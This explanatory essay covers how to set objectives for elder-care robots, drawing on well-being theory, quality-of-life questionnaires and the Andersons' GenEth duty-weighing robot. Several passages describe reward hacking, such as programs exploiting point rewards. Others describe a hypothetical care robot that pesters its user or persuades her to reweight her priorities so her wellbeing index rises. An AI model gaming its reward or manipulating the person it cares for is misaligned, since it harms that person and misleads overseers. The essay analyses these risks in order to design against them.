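# Giving Elder-Care Robots Objectives That Fit the Individual

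## What it means to give a care robot an objective

A care robot is a machine that helps, prompts or keeps company with a person who needs care. Some care robots lift people out of bed, some watch for falls, and others hold conversations, lead exercises or remind people to take their pills. Interest in them has grown as populations age and care workers become scarce. Whoever builds a care robot has to decide what it should achieve. A lifting aid should move the person without hurting anyone. The objective is much harder to define for a robot that suggests a walk and, when the old person says no, must either drop the subject or ask again. The right response depends on what makes that person's life better. The care-receiver, the person who receives the care, may want one thing in the morning and another on reflection. A carer, meaning any human who gives care, paid or unpaid, may want something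 different from either. Somebody also has to put an account of what is better for the person into a form a machine can use, and the robot can act only on that account.

### Care robots in 2026

Nursing homes use robots mainly for heavy work. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) reports on 935 Japanese nursing homes that answered a public agency's survey in late 2025. Of these, 25.2% had robots that help to move residents, 18.5% had robots for monitoring or communication and 14.2% had bathing robots. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, the Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's summary of a study of Japanese homes, counts both bed and fall sensors and social robots that offer company and mental stimulation as "monitoring or communication" robots. Among the surveyed homes with robots, 82.8% reported a lighter load for staff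 and 35.4% reported better care, but these answers came from operators, not residents. In a Shenzhen nursing home that Li, Chen and Yu (2026) describe in *How large is China’s companion robot market?*, robots recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess.

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the closest thing many old people have to a care robot in private homes is a smart speaker, and that humanoid robots are still far from useful in most of those homes. Trials tend to be small. In *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), a robot led daily cognitive therapy sessions for nine people with dementia over one week. They completed nearly half the sessions, often with a relative's help in getting started. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) found a significant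 gap between what assistive robots could do and old people's willingness to use them for long. In a survey of 104 people aged 65 and over, reported in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 32.7% wanted safety checks while they bathed or used the toilet, and 31.7% worried about a robot touching them.

Sanborn (2025) reports in *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* that University of New Hampshire researchers put robots that run without an operator into the homes of five families living with dementia, for about six months each. The team set up one robot to remind a participant to take a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65°F (18°C). Another household needed an alarm for a husband with a healing hip who sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. A newer robot from the same laboratory, a wheeled model that sells for nearly $30,000, works in the home of Brian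 and Brenda Marquis, who call it Robbie. Brian is 59, younger than most care-receivers, and has a brain injury and dementia. Robbie asks him whether he wants to exercise, reminds him to eat and drink, and prompts him to wash, but only once he has gone into the bathroom. Brenda can now leave him at home while she goes out for groceries. One man in the five-family study misjudged which reminders he would want. He had shown interest in a daily reminder to wear the right shoes for a walk, but then found it intrusive because he already knew how to dress for one.

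### Objectives, rewards and proxies

An objective is whatever a system's makers build or train it to bring about. Robbie has one only in a loose sense. The people who wrote the care protocol on the couple's wall presumably wanted Brian to eat, wash and keep moving, but Robbie's software only matches a time or a place with a prompt. A robot that has to learn which prompts to give needs an objective expressed in numbers.

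The usual framework is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program is in some situation, or state, takes an action, and arrives in a new state. A reward function gives a number to each combination of state and action. The program starts by acting more or less at random and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total of its future rewards as large as possible on average. Designers often shrink later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The program then maximises the expected value of

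r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on.

Anna is an invented care-receiver of 84 who lives alone and is devoted to her garden. Her balance is bad enough that a fall is a real risk, and lately she has begun to forget things, such as a pan on the stove or whether she has already watered the beans. Her doctor recommends balance exercises, so an engineer gives her care robot a reward of 1 for every day she completes a session and 0 for every other day. Suppose the robot can pester her until she gives in, which works today but makes her unplug it tomorrow, for a total reward of 1. Or it can ask once and accept a refusal, which works on half of all days for as long as she keeps the robot, for a total of 0.5/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The robot's choice therefore depends on γ, which looks like a technical detail. With γ at 0.9, asking once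 yields 5 and the robot accepts her refusals, but with γ at 0.3 it yields only about 0.7, so the robot pesters her.

The number of completed sessions is also only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone cares about. Anna's doctor cares about her steadiness, and Anna, if she cares about the exercises at all, cares because steadiness lets her keep getting out to her roses. A robot can raise the number of sessions without making Anna steadier or helping her get out to her roses.

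### Where the objective comes from

A designer can write the reward function by hand, but programs find ways to score that the designer never imagined. Christian's essay *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) describes two graduate students in the 1990s who built a football-playing program and rewarded it with a fraction of a goal for taking possession of the ball. The program learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate its paddle, gaining possession many times a second. In 2016 another program, rewarded with points in a boat-racing game, left the course and circled endlessly in a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing. Anna's robot could similarly cut her exercise session to a single knee bend. Christian describes the relation behind hand-written rewards as that of a superior who sets incentives and a subordinate who follows them. Parents also set incentives, but they set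 them for the child in their care, and only as a temporary tactic. Anna's situation differs from both because the robot's incentives are probably set by an engineer or a health service, while she lives with the result.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes what a person does, infers the reward function that the person seems to be pursuing, and adopts it. Researchers at Stanford used the method to train a model helicopter to perform stunts from the flights of expert pilots. A home robot that saw Anna reach for a coffee cup would have to infer that the goal is for Anna, not the robot, to have the coffee. Christian compares this relation to that of teacher and apprentice, and finds it closer to care, since the helper takes on the other person's goals. But people can demonstrate only what they can at least attempt, which is a serious restriction for someone whose body is failing.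 Behaviour can also have several explanations, each calling for different help. If Anna stays out of her garden for a week, she may have lost interest, her knees may hurt, or she may have forgotten that she meant to sow the peas. Christian also points out that a system that adopted the apparent goals of a compulsive gambler would make the gambling easier.

A third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on the fact that people can often recognise a thing they can neither define nor perform. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. They repeatedly showed a person two short clips of its movements and asked which was closer to a backflip. After a few hundred choices, made in about an hour, the robot could do one. Developers of chatbots then applied the method to text. Hired raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict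 which answer they will prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. Christian likens the outcome to the response that a focus group would approve of most. For a care robot, it matters a great deal who is in the focus group, because strangers at a screen may prefer a cheerful reply and Anna's daughter a cautious one. Anna can judge the replies herself, but her approval is one more proxy, and a system can learn to win it without helping her.

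None of these methods determines when a helper should refuse. Christian lists several possible grounds for refusing: the helper or the wider community has values of its own, the person's future self will be grateful, the person has higher purposes that conflict with what they want at the moment, or some things are good for people whatever they want. Most of the examples concern children, such as a child with a piece of metal at an electrical socket, and don't apply well to Anna. A parent can justify a refusal by what the child will think as an adult, but Anna has been an adult for more than sixty years, so anyone who overrules her for her own good needs a better justification than her future gratitude.

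### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that only the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience counts. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not it feels good. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them.

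Suppose Anna has a free afternoon in March, and the robot can encourage one of three ways to spend it. Old film comedies always make her laugh. The roses need pruning, and she wants to do that more than anything else, but it is cold, her hands will ache, and she will be cross when she cannot remember which bushes she has done. A balance class at the community hall would strengthen her legs and put her among neighbours, but it bores her and she would rather stay at home. A hedonist who counts that afternoon's feelings would choose the comedies, a preference theorist would choose the roses, and someone whose list of what is good for a person has health and friendship near the top would choose the class.

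These verdicts depend on the details. A hedonist who considers the long term will count the months of pain after a broken hip, and may also favor the balance class. A preference theorist has to consider that Anna also wants to stay in her own house, and that one bad fall on the icy path could force her to leave it. Many preference theorists therefore give weight only to considered preferences, meaning what a person wants for their own life when informed, unhurried and free of pressure. A list that includes achievement and control over one's own life also gives a reason to prune roses.

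Each view also has a long-standing objection. If pleasant experience is all that matters, then Anna is doing well when she is mildly sedated and smiling at a film of someone else's garden, and few people would want that for their mother. Preferences can rest on mistakes, and people who have little often stop wanting more. Someone has to write the list, and they may leave out the one thing that matters most to the person.

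In *Designing for flourishing*, Klier and Lugrin (2025) take five components of well-being for social robots from the psychologist Martin Seligman: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Positive emotion is what a hedonist would measure, while the other four look more like entries on an objective list. Klier and Lugrin add three psychological needs that a robot's activities should meet, namely autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others), and five domains of activity, from daily routine to physical exercise. A storytelling robot, for instance, could let the listener decide how the plot continues, set small riddles, and encourage the listener to share the story with family. They also suggest a reminder to water the garden plants, which would suit Anna well.

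To measure the effect, Klier and Lugrin would give people a questionnaire with three items for each component before they use the robot, and a reworded version about the session. For example, "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" becomes a question about joy during the game. The designer could then see from a low score which component to improve. Klier and Lugrin made the model for old people without cognitive impairment and have not yet tested it. It also has no rule for trading one component against another, which matters because people weigh them differently. They cite research in which nursing-home residents put relatedness above autonomy and competence, but with considerable variation between individuals.

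Klier and Lugrin also chose components partly because they were easy to measure. They passed over a rival model that includes personal growth and purpose in life, partly because a short spell with a robot can hardly change those. That reason makes sense when planning an experiment, but it is a strange basis for deciding what a good life contains. One of their examples shows the risk. To get an old person to air the room, the robot says that it needs fresh air itself, so that the person has the satisfaction of looking after it. The person's score for meaning might go up even though the robot doesn't need air.

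### Five targets for Anna

A designer who wanted to give Anna's robot an objective could choose among at least five targets.

| Target | What the robot could record | How it could go wrong for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Present mood | Smiles, tone of voice, a quick "How do you feel?" | Comedies every afternoon |
| Stated satisfaction | Her ratings of her life, her day or the robot | She says "fine" out of politeness, or has forgotten a bad morning |
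| Observed choices | What she starts, finishes and turns down | A forgotten plan looks like a lack of interest |
| Considered preferences | What she says in unhurried conversations, with the risks and options explained | The answers take time to get, and may go out of date |
| Objective goods | Falls, sleep, exercise, visits from friends | She is safe, well rested and never outdoors |

Measured happiness, or readings of present mood, comes closest to what a hedonist wants, although it captures only the moment. Observed choices and considered preferences both fit the preference theorist's view, and they can conflict. Christian cites work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting and liking depend on separate systems in the brain. Even a perfect record of Anna's choices would therefore not show what she enjoys, let alone what she would choose on reflection. Stated satisfaction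 fits none of the three families neatly, since a person who rates her life may be reporting a feeling, making a judgement or being polite.

A designer can measure Anna's mood, ratings, choices and falls within a day, but not her considered preferences, which become harder to recover each month as her memory worsens. In April she may say, after thinking it over, that she would rather risk a fall than give up the garden. If she has forgotten saying so by October, a robot that has logged only her smiles and steps will have no record of it.

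## Questionnaires that let each person define a good life

Somebody could record what Anna wants by interviewing her now, while she can still explain it. In the early 1990s, psychologists at the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland developed an interview for roughly this purpose, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL). Most quality-of-life questionnaires have a fixed list of topics, so a woman who cares about her roses but not her stairs still has to answer the question about stairs. SEIQoL lets the person choose the topics. In a shorter version, SEIQoL-DW (for "direct weighting"), the person also directly sets how much each topic counts. The answers combine into a single score from 0 to 100, which could serve as a care robot's objective.

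### The interview and the index

*Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL)* (O'Boyle, Browne and colleagues, 1995) contains a script for the interviewer, who explains that people differ in what matters to them and then asks for the five areas of life that matter most at the moment. The answers have to be areas, such as marriage, rather than individuals, such as a wife. The interviewer offers no examples, and reads out a list of common answers only if the person is stuck. Next to each area, the interviewer writes what the person means by it. Someone who names golf may value the company, or still being able to walk the course. Anna's garden could mean the flowers or the neighbour who talks to her over the fence, so a robot that stored only the word "garden" might bring her house plants when she wanted conversation.

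The person then draws five bars on a chart 100 millimetres high that runs from "worst possible" to "best possible". The height of each bar in millimetres is the score for that area. Next, the person turns five overlapping coloured discs to form a pie chart in which the size of each slice shows how much that area matters. A scale around the rim gives the weights, which add up to 100. Some people confuse the two tasks and draw tall bars for whatever they care about most, so the interviewer has to explain again. Afterwards the interviewer notes how long it took, whether the person understood the task or seemed tired, and how far to trust the answers.

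With weights w and scores s, the index is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅) / 100

Suppose Anna gives the answers below, and her robot then keeps her indoors. Her hip stops aching and she no longer falls, so she rates her health much higher, but she hardly sees the garden.

| Area | Weight | Score now | Score if the robot keeps her indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Garden | 25 | 40 | 10 |
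| Own home | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Faith | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Health | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| **Index with Anna's weights** | | **64** | **60.5** |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **62** | **64** |

Losing 30 points on the garden lowers her index by 7.5 points, and gaining 40 on health raises it by only 4. With equal weights, the same changes would lower it by 6 and raise it by 8. A robot would therefore keep her indoors if it maximised the plain average, but not if it maximised her own index.

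O'Boyle and colleagues intended the interview mainly to describe one person, and added the index to compare groups. They warn against reading the index without the scores and weights used to calculate it. Someone who scores every area at 64 has the same index as Anna, but doesn't have her trouble with the garden.

### Whether old people can do it

Nearly all healthy old people living at home can complete SEIQoL-DW. In *Quality of life and its correlates in octogenarians* (2008), 96 of 98 members of a group born in 1921, with an average age of 82, did so. Their mean index was 74.0, and the areas they named most often were health, family, relationships, finances and social pastimes. They had taken part in earlier rounds of the same research, so they were probably more used to tests than most people their age.

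Dempster and Donnelly (2000), in *How well do elderly people complete individualised quality of life measures*, had less success with a similar interview. They saw 36 people aged 66 to 95 who were leaving hospital, many after a fracture or a hip replacement. Instead of turning discs, these people divided an imaginary £100 among the areas they wanted to improve. Of the 36, 31 could name at least one area, and all 31 could score and rank their areas. Nine of them could not divide the money, and among everyone over 75, 57% failed to complete the weighting. Dempster and Donnelly suggest that ranking could replace weighting, but from a ranking Anna's robot could learn only that she puts the garden above her health, not whether a large gain in health makes up for a small loss in the garden.

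The evidence on dementia is thinner and mostly discouraging. Dempster and Donnelly cite a study in which 14 of 20 people with mild dementia could not or would not finish the original SEIQoL. That version uses judgement analysis, in which people rate imaginary lives and a statistical model estimates how much weight they give each part of life. O'Boyle and colleagues hoped that the discs would be easier for people with reduced cognition, but had tested them only on healthy adults.

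Even healthy people's weights can change within days. Browne, O'Boyle and colleagues (1997), in *Development of a direct weighting procedure for quality of life domains*, had 40 healthy people set their weights twice, 7 to 10 days apart. The weights from the discs changed by 4.5 points on average and those from judgement analysis by 8.4. When the researchers later showed people several sets of weights, only 55% recognised the set they had made with the discs. A change of this size could decide whether the robot should keep Anna indoors. If she moved 5 points from the garden to health, the weights would be 20 and 15, and her index would be 63.5 whether the robot kept her indoors or not.

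Researchers also disagree about whether personal weights are worth collecting. In *Measurement accuracy in assessing patient's quality of life* (2009), 194 cancer patients stated which areas of life mattered most to them, and weighting their scores accordingly brought no advantage. This is not very surprising, because weighted and unweighted averages of the same scores tend to be close, as Anna's 64 and 62 are. The weights matter more when an action improves one area of life but worsens another, and a care robot faces that choice every time it discourages something risky.

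Browne, O'Boyle and colleagues (1994), in *Individual quality of life in the healthy elderly*, interviewed 56 healthy old people twice, a year apart. Their health declined significantly over the year, but they did not give it more weight. A designer who didn't ask would probably assume that health matters more to people as they get frailer.

### Goals instead of areas

Goal Attainment Scaling starts from what a person wants to achieve by a certain date. The person and a clinician agree on a few goals, describe in advance what would count as better or worse than expected, and later score each goal from −2 to +2, where 0 is the expected result. *Study protocol for The GOAL Trial*, a plan for a trial with frail older people who have kidney disease, gives the usual formula for combining the goals:

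T = 50 + 10 Σwx / √(0.7 Σw² + 0.3 (Σw)²)

Here x is the score on a goal and w is its weight. The square root adjusts for the number of goals and their weights. If the scores on each goal have a standard deviation of 1 and the scores on any two goals correlate at 0.3, the square root equals the standard deviation of Σwx, so T has a standard deviation of 10. A person who meets every goal exactly as expected scores 50.

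Suppose Anna and her doctor agree that by July she will garden on three mornings a week, with a weight of 2, and do two balance sessions a week, with a weight of 1. She gardens on four mornings, which they had agreed to rate +1, but does only one balance session, which they had agreed to rate −1. The weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1. Dividing this by √(0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9) ≈ 2.49, multiplying by 10 and adding 50 gives a score of about 54. If the ratings had been −1 for gardening and +1 for balance sessions, her score would have been about 46.

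Goals suit a robot well because it can count Anna's mornings in the garden far more easily than it can measure how she rates her garden. Goals also expire, so someone has to talk to her again. But how personal the method is depends on the conversation that sets the goals. In *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease Using Mobile-Health Cardiac Rehabilitation in RESILIENT*, each patient chose one goal with a coordinator's help. In *Treatment in a Geriatric Day Hospital improve individualized outcome measures using Goal Attainment Scaling*, the clinical team chose the goals. The team also set each patient's condition on admission at 0, so an overall score of 50 in that study would mean that nothing had changed.

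People with dementia often have little say in setting their own goals. *Setting individualised goals for people living with dementia and their family carers*, a review of goal-setting measures, covers 19 studies that used Goal Attainment Scaling. Family carers were the main participants in goal-setting in ten of them, and people with dementia in only two. In another study, two geriatricians and a nurse set the goals for care-home residents.

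### Weights from other people

Public bodies that pay for care need to compare its effects on thousands of people, so economists have built questionnaires with one set of weights for everybody. *Valuing the ICECAP Capability Index for Older People*, by Coast, Flynn and colleagues, describes ICECAP-O, a questionnaire they designed to help allocate money across health and social care. The researchers drew its five attributes from interviews with older people about what made their lives good. The attributes are attachment (love and friendship), security, role (doing something that people value), enjoyment and control. Each question concerns what a person *can* have or do. Coast and colleagues take this idea of capability from the economist Amartya Sen, who contrasts someone who is starving with someone who has food but chooses to fast. By this standard, Anna's robot need not push her into company,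 as long as she could have company if she wanted it.

To get the weights, interviewers showed 16 imaginary lives to people aged 65 and over. Each life mixed good and bad levels of the five attributes, and the person picked the best and worst thing about it. A statistical model turned these choices into a value for every answer, on a scale from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). According to *Quality of life in older adults following a hip fracture*, the British values come from 255 older people. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments for use as QALYs* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) lists them. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, combines length and quality of life in one unit.

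Suppose Anna's robot talks her into giving up the garden. She now thinks about the future with "only a little concern" instead of "some concern", which adds 0.041 to her score. Her answers on role and enjoyment each drop from the top level to the next one down, which subtracts 0.013 and 0.002. If nothing else changes, her score rises by 0.026. Anna might weigh these things quite differently from the 255 people, but ICECAP-O doesn't use her own weights. The pressure itself would lower her score only if it made her feel less independent.

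The weights also depend on how researchers obtain them. The 255 people mostly had to imagine the lives they judged. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* instead calculated weights from how satisfied people were with the lives they actually had. With these new weights, the same group's mean ICECAP-O score fell from 0.814 to 0.716, mainly because the middle levels of enjoyment were worth much less. Anna's loss of enjoyment would then probably lower her score by more than 0.002.

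The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, or ASCOT, works similarly, with eight areas of life that care services can affect. The University of Kent (2025) defines one of them, dignity, as the effect of support and care on a person's sense of self and personal significance. Including dignity is useful for a care robot because nagging could lower the score even when it gets the exercises done. But the weights again come from other people, often younger ones. *Population-based preference weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* bases its weights on an online survey of 1,000 adults from Austria's general population. The OQoL-7, which Henchoz, Büla and colleagues (2020) examined in *Validity of the older people quality of life-7 domains (OQoL-7) scale*, is a compromise. It has seven fixed areas, but each older person rates how important each area is and how satisfied they are with it.

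In 2020 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a well-being standard for AI developers. Developers who follow it identify whom a system will affect, choose indicators from domains such as health, community and satisfaction with life, collect data on those indicators and revise the system accordingly. They might consult or survey Anna, but the assessment concerns effects on groups of people, and the standard has no method for turning one user's priorities into weights. A robot that made most of its users slightly more satisfied could do well in the assessment even if it didn't suit her.

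### When someone else answers

As Anna's memory gets worse, her daughter or a nurse will probably start to answer for her. Researchers have compared these stand-in ratings with people's own mainly on the QoL-AD, a scale for people with Alzheimer's disease. Its 13 items are each scored from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), so totals run from 13 to 52. Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease …*, analysed data on 1,330 people with dementia in eight European countries. The average total was 33.2 when people rated themselves and 29.8 when stand-ins rated them. The gap was 4.7 points in private homes, where relatives and other unpaid carers did the rating, and 1 point in care homes, where staff did it. Römhild and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of more than 3 points would matter.

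A robot could not correct for this by adding a few points to the daughter's rating, because the gap varies so much from pair to pair. In about 95% of pairs, the stand-in's total was between 15.7 points below and 8.5 points above the person's own. On "life as a whole", the two ratings agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. People living at home rated their ability to do things for fun at 2.4 on average, while their carers rated it at 1.7.

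The wording of the question accounts for part of the gap between people's ratings of their own lives and the ratings stand-ins give for them. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) pooled 96 studies in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives …* and found a gap of 0.53 standard deviations when stand-ins gave their own view of the person's life, and 0.25 when they answered as they thought the person would. Two of the studies used both wordings. In one, people with dementia rated themselves at 34.7 on the QoL-AD, while carers gave 32.1 when answering as the person would and 29.5 when giving their own view. The gap also widened with the severity of the dementia, rising from 0.39 in mild dementia to 1.28 in severe dementia when stand-ins gave their own view, though the last figure rests on only four comparisons.

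Engel and colleagues also cite earlier interviews suggesting that people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare them with who they used to be. Carers also judge visible things such as mobility better than feelings. In the data that Römhild and colleagues analysed, the more burdened a carer at home felt, the further the carer's rating fell below the person's own. But everything the researchers measured about the people with dementia and where they lived explained only 13% of the variation in this gap.

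It's unclear whether professionals judge a person's quality of life better than relatives do. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, found that home-care nurses' ratings were closer to people's own reports than relatives' ratings were. But Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, pooled 1,290 ratings and found no overall difference between relatives and staff. Römhild and colleagues could not separate the effect of the rater from that of the setting, because only staff rated people in care homes.

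A lower stand-in rating may be accurate, since a person with dementia may have forgotten a miserable week that her daughter remembers. Still, Engel and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own lives reliably, and both they and Römhild and colleagues treat a stand-in rating as a supplement to the person's own, not a replacement. If a robot learned only from the daughter's answers, what it learned would partly reflect how tired she is.

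### When the standard moves

The meaning of Anna's own ratings can also change. Psychologists call this response shift, and Römhild and colleagues define it as resulting from a change in the person's standards, values or understanding of the subject. Anna might score six pots on a windowsill at 70 because she has stopped comparing them with her old flower beds. She might come to care less about plants and more about her grandchildren. She might also come to think of "the garden" as the view from her chair.

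O'Boyle and colleagues partly solve the problem with repeated interviews. At each one, the interviewer asks for a new set of five areas, then repeats the procedure with the areas from the first interview. Suppose that after six months indoors Anna no longer mentions the garden. She gives its 25 points to television, which she scores at 80, and scores her health at 70. If her other answers stay the same, her new index is 78. With the areas and weights from April, and a garden score of 10, it is 60.5.

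Neither number is simply right. Many people with severe disabilities report a good quality of life, which surprises outsiders, and Anna may have found a life she likes. She may also have given up. A person who sees both numbers can ask her about it, but a robot that receives only the 78 as its reward will learn that keeping her indoors worked.

### From assessment to target

Researchers have so far used these scores to assess lives and services. *The contribution of home-based technology to older people's quality of life in extra care housing* included a simplified SEIQoL in a questionnaire for residents. But software may soon have access to the scores. In *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents' quality of life in English care homes*, Towers, Rand and colleagues tested whether homes could store such ratings, completed by staff, in digital care records. A developer could then connect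 a robot to the records and train it to raise the ratings. The likely result is what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people or machines try to raise it.

A robot could easily raise Anna's SEIQoL-DW index because she controls the weights and it can talk to her. If it persuades her that the garden no longer matters and that her home matters more, the garden's 25 points of weight move from an area she scores at 40 to one she scores at 90. Her index rises from 64 to 76.5 without any improvement in her life. A robot that also conducted the interviews could schedule one for the evening after her daughter's visit, or suggest areas that happen to be going well. The interviewer's script guards against leading questions, but it is designed for an interviewer who gains nothing from a high score.

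The formula also permits trades that Anna would never accept. Because it adds the scores, 11 extra points on family more than make up for her health falling from 30 to 0, the worst she can imagine. This hardly matters when someone uses the total to describe her life, but it matters a great deal when a machine searches for the easiest way to raise it. Goal Attainment Scaling is vulnerable if the robot helps to set the goals, because it could steer Anna toward easy ones. She could then reach +2 on both and score 74 while gardening no more than she did before.

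Interviews are also too rare to train a robot that acts hundreds of times a day. A developer would probably fill the gaps with a model that predicts Anna's index from her voice, face and movements, and the robot would then maximise the prediction. That would bring back the proxies that the interview was meant to replace.

A safer design would leave the interview answers out of the robot's reward. A person with no stake in the result could ask the questions, and the robot could treat the answers as limits, for example by never doing anything that makes one of Anna's five areas much worse. Staff could then use the index to check on the robot, ignoring changes of a few points. The developer could also fix Anna's areas and weights in April, so that the robot gains nothing by persuading her to care less about the garden. But if she later tires of gardening for her own reasons, the robot will keep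 protecting it until somebody asks her again.

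## A robot that weighs duties learned from ethicists

A care robot can also work without a score to maximise. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built a robot that compares the actions available at a given moment and takes the one ethicists would judge best. Their main example is a robot that reminds someone to take medicine. If the person refuses, the robot must either accept the refusal or notify an overseer, typically a doctor. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran, to make this choice. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

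The Andersons build on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless another outweighs it. A person should keep promises, for example, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Defenders of this view have offered no rule for deciding which duty takes priority, because they think the answer is obvious in each case. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons reply that people's intuitions differ, and that people tend to stress whichever duty lets them do what they want. They wanted a computer to derive a rule for weighing duties from cases on which ethicists agree.

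### From verdicts to a rule

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, represent each action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, a negative number means it violates the duty, and the number's size gives the degree. If someone refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it, notifying the overseer satisfies the duty to prevent harm by one degree and violates the duty to respect autonomy by one degree, so its list is (1, −1). The list for not notifying is (−1, 1).

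A case is the difference between two such lists, with the worse action subtracted from the better one. Ethicists judge that notifying is better here, so the case is

(1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2)

Notifying is two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. The program also stores the reverse, (−2, 2), as an example of a wrong verdict.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the program that learns from these cases. The program, also called GenEth, starts with a rule so loose that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum difference between two actions that the rule requires on each duty, until the rule no longer allows any of the wrong verdicts. If this also excludes a right verdict, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. This method, inductive logic programming, suits ethics because it can work with a handful of examples.

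Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the same program, shows how an ethicist taught it about medication. The ethicist first entered the case above, in which refusing the medicine leads to harm. In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient more comfortable, and the ethicist judged that the robot should not notify anyone. The program could not account for this judgment, because notifying was better on benefit and no other duty was involved, so it prompted the ethicist for another consideration. The ethicist added respect for autonomy. In a third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist wanted the robot to notify. This case had the same numbers as the comfort medicine but the opposite verdict, so the program flagged a contradiction. The ethicist resolved it by widening the scale for benefit, which now ran from −2 to 2 instead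 of −1 to 1.

GenEth learned a rule with three clauses from these three cases. One action is preferable to another if it meets any clause. Here Δ is the first action's degree on a duty minus the second action's, and a positive Δharm means the first action *prevents* more harm.

| Clause | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Δharm ≥ 1 | The action prevents more harm |
| Benefit | Δbenefit ≥ 3 | The action brings the person much more benefit |
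| Autonomy | Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 | The action respects the person's wishes about as well or better, and gives up little on harm and no great benefit |

To illustrate such a rule at work, the Andersons imagine a robot called EthEl in an assisted-living home. EthEl reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this. By the time of the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. He ignores the robot, which explains the problem to him, gets no answer and goes to tell a nurse. The Andersons give no numbers for this scene, but the degrees from the training cases produce the same behaviour:

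| Situation | Comparison | Δharm | Δbenefit | Δautonomy | Clause met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only comfort is at stake | Notify over wait | 0 | 2 | −2 | None |
| | Wait over notify | 0 | −2 | 2 | Autonomy |
| Much pain is close | Notify over wait | 2 | 2 | −2 | Harm |
| | Wait over notify | −2 | −2 | 2 | None |

The resident's refusal has the same weight in both situations. The robot changes its behaviour only because the medicine now prevents harm.

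### From the rule to the robot

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, list what the overseer enters into Nao: when the person should take the medicine, the most harm that could follow from missing it (none, some or considerable), how many hours that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how many hours it would take to lose that good. The robot calculates from these inputs how the degrees change over the day. It may therefore accept a refusal at ten in the morning but e-mail the doctor about the same refusal in the afternoon.

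A later version, built with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, has more actions to choose from. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, lists six: charging its battery, reminding, engaging with the person, warning, notifying and looking for a task. Ten perceptions, such as "refused medication" and "persistent immobility", determine how far each action satisfies or violates seven duties. The robot ranks the actions by its learned rule and carries out the highest-ranked one. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the system in simulation and on a real robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*.

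The robot compares its present actions instead of adding up future rewards, so it gains nothing by wearing Anna down or persuading her to care less about her garden. But considering only the present also makes the robot short-sighted. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge in *GENETH* that a better system would account for whether an action can wait.

Anyone can also read the rule. If the robot notifies a nurse, she can look up which clause it applied and which of the ethicists' cases that clause came from. Someone who disagrees with its decision can then point to the case or number that seems wrong, which is hardly possible with a reward model trained on thousands of ratings.

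### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons tested GenEth's rules against the judgement of ethicists. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions covering four areas, each with its own rule: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140 (88%), and on every question a majority agreed with it.

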